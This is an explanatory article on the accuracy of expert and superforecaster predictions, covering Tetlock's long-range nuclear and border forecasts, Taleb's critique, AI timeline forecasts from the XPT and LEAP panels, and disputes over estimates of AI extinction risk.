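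Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who mostly worked alone and did little updating. The institute acknowledges that its baseline is growing less reliable and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. A contest with fresh human forecasts also came out close to a tie. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

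AI is therefore roughly level with the best human forecasters on standard short-range questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the open problem is how well this success carries over to other kinds of question, such as what would happen if a certain party won an election. The progress of AI forecasters is also hard for radical skeptics to explain, because if accuracy were luck, there would be no reason to expect newer models to keep scoring better than older ones.

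### Do tournaments miss the events that matter?

IARPA wanted quick feedback, so its question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening and that would soon be decided. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other volunteers looking 100 days ahead, so their advantage lasted for most of a year. A skeptic can accept these results and still think forecasting fails over longer periods or for the rare events that do the most damage.

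Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who popularized the term "black swan" for rare events with huge effects, pressed the second point. In 2022 he and his colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade". They are concerned with quantities such as deaths in wars and pandemics, where a few extreme cases can outweigh all the others combined. A yes-or-no question about whether an epidemic will kill more than 1,000 people has the same answer whether it kills 2,000 or 20 million. The Brier score has a related weakness, since the average penalty for an error in a probability is the square of that error. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event with a 1% chance loses only 0.0001 points on average, even if the event is a nuclear war.

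Tetlock and colleagues reply that the tournaments were meant to help analysts give better probabilities for events in the near future, some of which may be early signs of a catastrophe, and were never meant to measure extreme risks. They estimate from earlier results that, to catch half of the events that happen, ordinary forecasters would raise false alarms for about 31% of the events that don't, and superforecasters for about 16%. They think reducing false alarms complements Taleb's approach, which is about how many false alarms society should tolerate for the sake of safety.

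They also argue that Taleb can't avoid using probabilities. He accepts that some warnings are frivolous, but dismissing a warning means judging it very unlikely to come true. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider.

They expect the benefits of selecting and training forecasters to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and they admit that nobody knows how quickly. Taleb's objection therefore doesn't refute the tournament results, but it limits them to fairly common events.

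### Forecasts made up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock had collected a little evidence on longer periods. He asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues could score the last of these forecasts in 2022. They compared specialists in each subject with the other forecasters, who were well-educated generalists, and with two simple rules. One always predicts no change, and the other gives every country the base rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

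| Brier score (0–1 scale, lower is better) | Specialists | Others | Base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear, all periods | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
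| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Borders, all periods | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Specialists did clearly better on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. Alarmism alone doesn't explain this, because when specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. One forecaster explained in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces deterred them, and singled out South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

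The specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. The researchers suggest this is because the causes of secession are less well understood than the engineering needed to build a bomb. Both groups still beat the base rate, but any attentive newspaper reader could do the same, because the base rate gives a peaceful border the same chance of changing as a disputed one.

Long-range forecasting is difficult partly because of the arithmetic. If a country has a 20% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in the first five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Most forecasters who saw some risk in the first five years raised their estimates for longer periods by too little. Proliferation specialists came closest to the correct figures. Meliorists can take some encouragement from this, since people can learn the formula.

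The researchers stress that the evidence is thin. They chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, so they had to round small risks down to zero or up to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers. The researchers compared 126 pairs of average scores and found the specialists' advantage highly significant. But Pakistan alone accounts for six of the pairs, because both groups judged it over three periods. The pairs are therefore not independent, and the result is less certain than the test implies.

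The nuclear result held under some alternative histories. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, the specialists' advantage grew slightly. Their advantage in forecasting nuclear war depended more on what actually happened. In 1997 proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no such war happened. They would have scored worse if one had broken out between 2007 and 2022, which is the danger Taleb had in mind.

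The researchers also fitted curves to the scores to project how accuracy might decline over longer time spans. On borders, forecasters looking a little more than 50 years ahead would do no better than if they always said 50%, while proliferation specialists would still beat that rule at 100 years. The curves are based on only three time spans, and always saying 50% is very easy to beat when most countries never change.

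### Could the two camps agree on a test?

Tetlock and colleagues don't declare a winner, because each camp could explain away almost any result. Skeptics can attribute the nuclear forecasts to easy questions and a calm period of history, while meliorists can attribute the border forecasts to hurried conditions or an immature science. The researchers doubt that hurry explains the result, because it should have handicapped specialists and generalists alike. But the larger problem is that neither camp had said beforehand what result would change its mind.

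Tetlock and colleagues propose that skeptics and meliorists design studies together and stake their reputations on the results in advance. The effect of expertise would be the average gap between specialists' and others' scores, divided by how much that gap varies between questions. Skeptics might bet that this effect is zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while meliorists might bet on 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. For nuclear weapons, the effect was 0.40 over all periods. If both bets are bell curves, that result is about 800 times likelier under the meliorists' bet. For borders, the effect was −0.08, which is about six times likelier under the skeptics' bet. The researchers wrote these bets after seeing the data, so the figures only illustrate how a real wager would work.

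Choosing the questions would be harder, since no one can list every question worth asking and draw a fair sample. The researchers suggest that each camp nominate tough but fair questions for the other, so that their biases offset each other. Because a losing side could still refuse to concede, the researchers want reviewers to give failing grades to anyone who backs out of a bet without offering a new, testable reason.

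## Can the arrival of advanced AI be forecast?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Radical skeptics doubt that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive, while meliorists think some estimates are better than others. Whether advanced AI would cause human extinction is a separate question, because a forecaster could be right about the date and wrong about the danger.

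### Why the date might be unpredictable

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI around 2010. He estimated that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second and extended a graph of computing power to find when supercomputers would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed by 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this example in 2021 to argue that the date depends on the computing power available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a smooth graph, and not knowing either of the others can ruin the forecast. Yudkowsky was confident that AGI would come eventually, so he was skeptical only about timing. He thought people almost never time a new invention correctly until it is about two years away, and often not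 even then.

Forecasters also disagree about which past cases to compare advanced AI with. Some participants in a 2022 tournament extrapolated from the latest AI models, while others considered 75 years of AI research and its many failed predictions. Kokotajlo points out that the Good Judgment Project asked short-range political questions, so its results don't directly show that comparing similar cases works for advanced AI, though he thinks the project's methods look like general skills.

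Past predictions of when human-level AI will arrive are not encouraging. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, collected 95 timelines published since 1950 and found that gaps of fifty years between them were common. About a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They argued that AI experts get almost no feedback on such guesses. They also thought people could predict the results of steady work much better than the arrival of new ideas. For example, they saw no good way to estimate how long it would take to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers.

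Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' timelines looked just like non-experts', was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but it was read as recording whether an expert had made the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In Armstrong's rough reanalysis, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. These differences don't show which group was more accurate. They may arise because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

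AI could also break the trends that forecasters rely on. If AI systems take over AI research, each generation could speed up work on the next. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters because it found disagreement about the size of this effect. This possibility is a reason to widen the range of forecast dates, especially toward earlier ones, but it doesn't make every date equally likely.

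### How the milestone changes the date

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained them to teammates and tried to change one another's minds. Rose Hadshar and the institute later compared their answers to several questions about advanced AI. The superforecasters' median answers varied greatly with the wording:

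| Milestone | Superforecasters' median answer |
|---|---|
| One AI system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers questions in many fields, solves interview-level coding problems and quickly learns an Atari game | 2060 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labor, or AI changes the economy as profoundly | 13% by 2070 |
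| World output in one year exceeds the previous record by more than 15% | 3.8% by 2070 |

The superforecasters thus gave a higher chance to AGI by 2050 under one definition than to AGI by 2070 under another. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, while 78 answered the last two in a follow-up survey that offered no reward for accuracy. The milestones also differ. A machine could pass a conversation test years before it replaced most workers, and it could replace many workers without making the world economy grow by 15% in a year.

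Skeptics can reasonably say that "when will AGI arrive?" is not yet a forecasting question. Meliorists can accept this and forecast narrower milestones instead, as long as nobody quotes those forecasts as dates for AGI itself.

### Can measured trends supply a date?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to improve on Moravec's method. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI (one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution) and when developers could afford that much. In 2020 she put the chance of such an AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI sooner.

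Cotra's model still depended on judgment. When researchers replaced some of her inputs with the XPT superforecasters' estimates, the estimated chance that the necessary computing power would be within reach by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. Cotra moved her median to 2040 within two years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and the gains from larger models, but judges that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Moravec had also been right about computing power, but his date was too early. Both cases support Yudkowsky's point that a good forecast of computing power doesn't give a good date for AGI.

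Shorter projections avoid some of this difficulty. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends trends in computing, investment, data and energy only to the end of the decade. METR tracks what AI can do more directly by measuring a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability.

The time horizon gives forecasters quick feedback. The Forecasting Research Institute included it in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy groups, and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. When one survey opened on April 20, 2026, AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert predicted that the horizon would reach 3.4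 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' longer forecasts fit poorly with their shorter ones. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate the horizon would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027, but the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. They may have expected progress to slow. They may also have underestimated compounding, as most of Tetlock's forecasters did when estimating the risk of nuclear proliferation over 25 years. By late 2026 AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not necessarily with 80% reliability.

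### How forecasters did on early AI questions

The XPT had 172 questions, and 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
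| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, gold-medal level by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI every time. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of about 0.95, and a forecast of 8.6% gets about 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

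Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individuals did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. The median forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Many questions concerned slow-changing quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which favored simple rules, so the overall result doesn't show that extending trends would have predicted the AI scores.

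Radical skeptics can point out that people with some of the best forecasting records in the world gave the Olympiad result about one chance in 43. Averaging their forecasts could do little about such an error, since it works by letting high guesses cancel low ones. However, all four misses stem from unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so they may amount to one large surprise rather than four independent failures.

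The direction of the errors is somewhat encouraging for meliorists, because a forecaster who keeps underestimating AI can learn to raise the next estimate. Random errors could not be corrected this way. Experts were also closer than superforecasters on all four tests, which suggests that knowledge of the field helped.

The XPT's climate questions weaken that last argument. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated the growth of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts' error was larger. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology but were closer to the truth only on AI, so their advantage there may partly reflect enthusiasm for their own field.

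### How timelines have moved

Since 2022 the superforecasters have come to expect faster AI progress than the experts do on some questions. In the XPT, their median date for the four-part test of advanced AI was 2060, compared with 2046 for experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's forecasts for a more demanding milestone, an AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050.

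Those dates assume that AGI will arrive this century and that most LEAP panelists will agree that it has. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. On that assumption, experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050.

In surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people has moved too. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the researchers had historically underestimated progress. Forecasts sometimes move later as well. Kokotajlo moved his later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

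Meliorists would expect good forecasters to respond to their mistakes, and the superforecasters seem to have done so. On a ten-level scale of how important AI will be by 2040, those who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' increase. But forecasters who had already taken account of the available evidence would be about as likely to move their dates later as earlier. Large moves in one direction suggest that the earlier dates were poor, and nobody can yet show that the new ones are better. Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029 when Murphy and colleagues compared them with the panel.

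Survey results also need careful reading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists problems such as biased samples, question framing and anchoring, in which a number people have just seen influences their answer. LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, which makes it possible to separate changes of mind from changes in who answers. It has also had a problem with wording. One question asked panelists to predict how other panelists would describe AI progress in 2030, and critics objected when the report treated the answers as ordinary probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute revised it.

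### The odds on a Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal check in the programming language Lean confirmed the proof.

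Many panelists had given low odds because mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another within five years is about 18%, close to the panel's figure for AI by 2030. Panelists with higher forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians might solve one within a year and a half. Another company solved one first, about twenty months after he said this, but his statement was still a better guide than the base rate.

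In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that Hassabis's statement was the main reason he gave 40% by 2030, twice the panel's median. He gave only 2% by 2027 because LEAP's rules count a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and it took more than seven in the one earlier case. The 2027 forecasts will almost certainly resolve as "no", and another seven-year delay would make the 2030 answer "no" too. A panelist who gave 2027 a high probability because they correctly expected AI to solve a problem soon would still get a bad score.

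Differently worded questions produced different forecasts. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 230 people had answered isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) by November 2025, putting the chance at 38%. Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), required the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the median forecast was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered.

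### Forecasts of extinction

Questions that resolve early can test AI timelines to some extent, but they are a much weaker test of extinction estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

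In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and records of small impacts, but extinction by AI has neither a close precedent nor a tested theory. Tetlock has argued that even events that seem unique can be compared with past ones. Greece leaving the euro, for example, could be compared with other failed negotiations and withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI is much less like any past event.

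They also argue that a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate tiny risks accurately. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another does too but never gives a forecast below 1%. If they answer different questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better Brier score, partly because luck affects the two sets of questions differently. If they answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that tens of thousands would be enough, still far more than the 400 or so questions that IARPA asked. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks many times over and still rank among the best.

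The XPT's results are consistent with this. People's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so the scores don't show whether the more worried or the less worried forecasters deserve more trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their beliefs when results are unlikely to embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

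Forecasts can also depend on how people are asked to express them. In a survey cited in discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's researchers expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who are more used to probabilities.

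Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extinction risk because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. More XPT questions come due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. The institute will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from those who don't.
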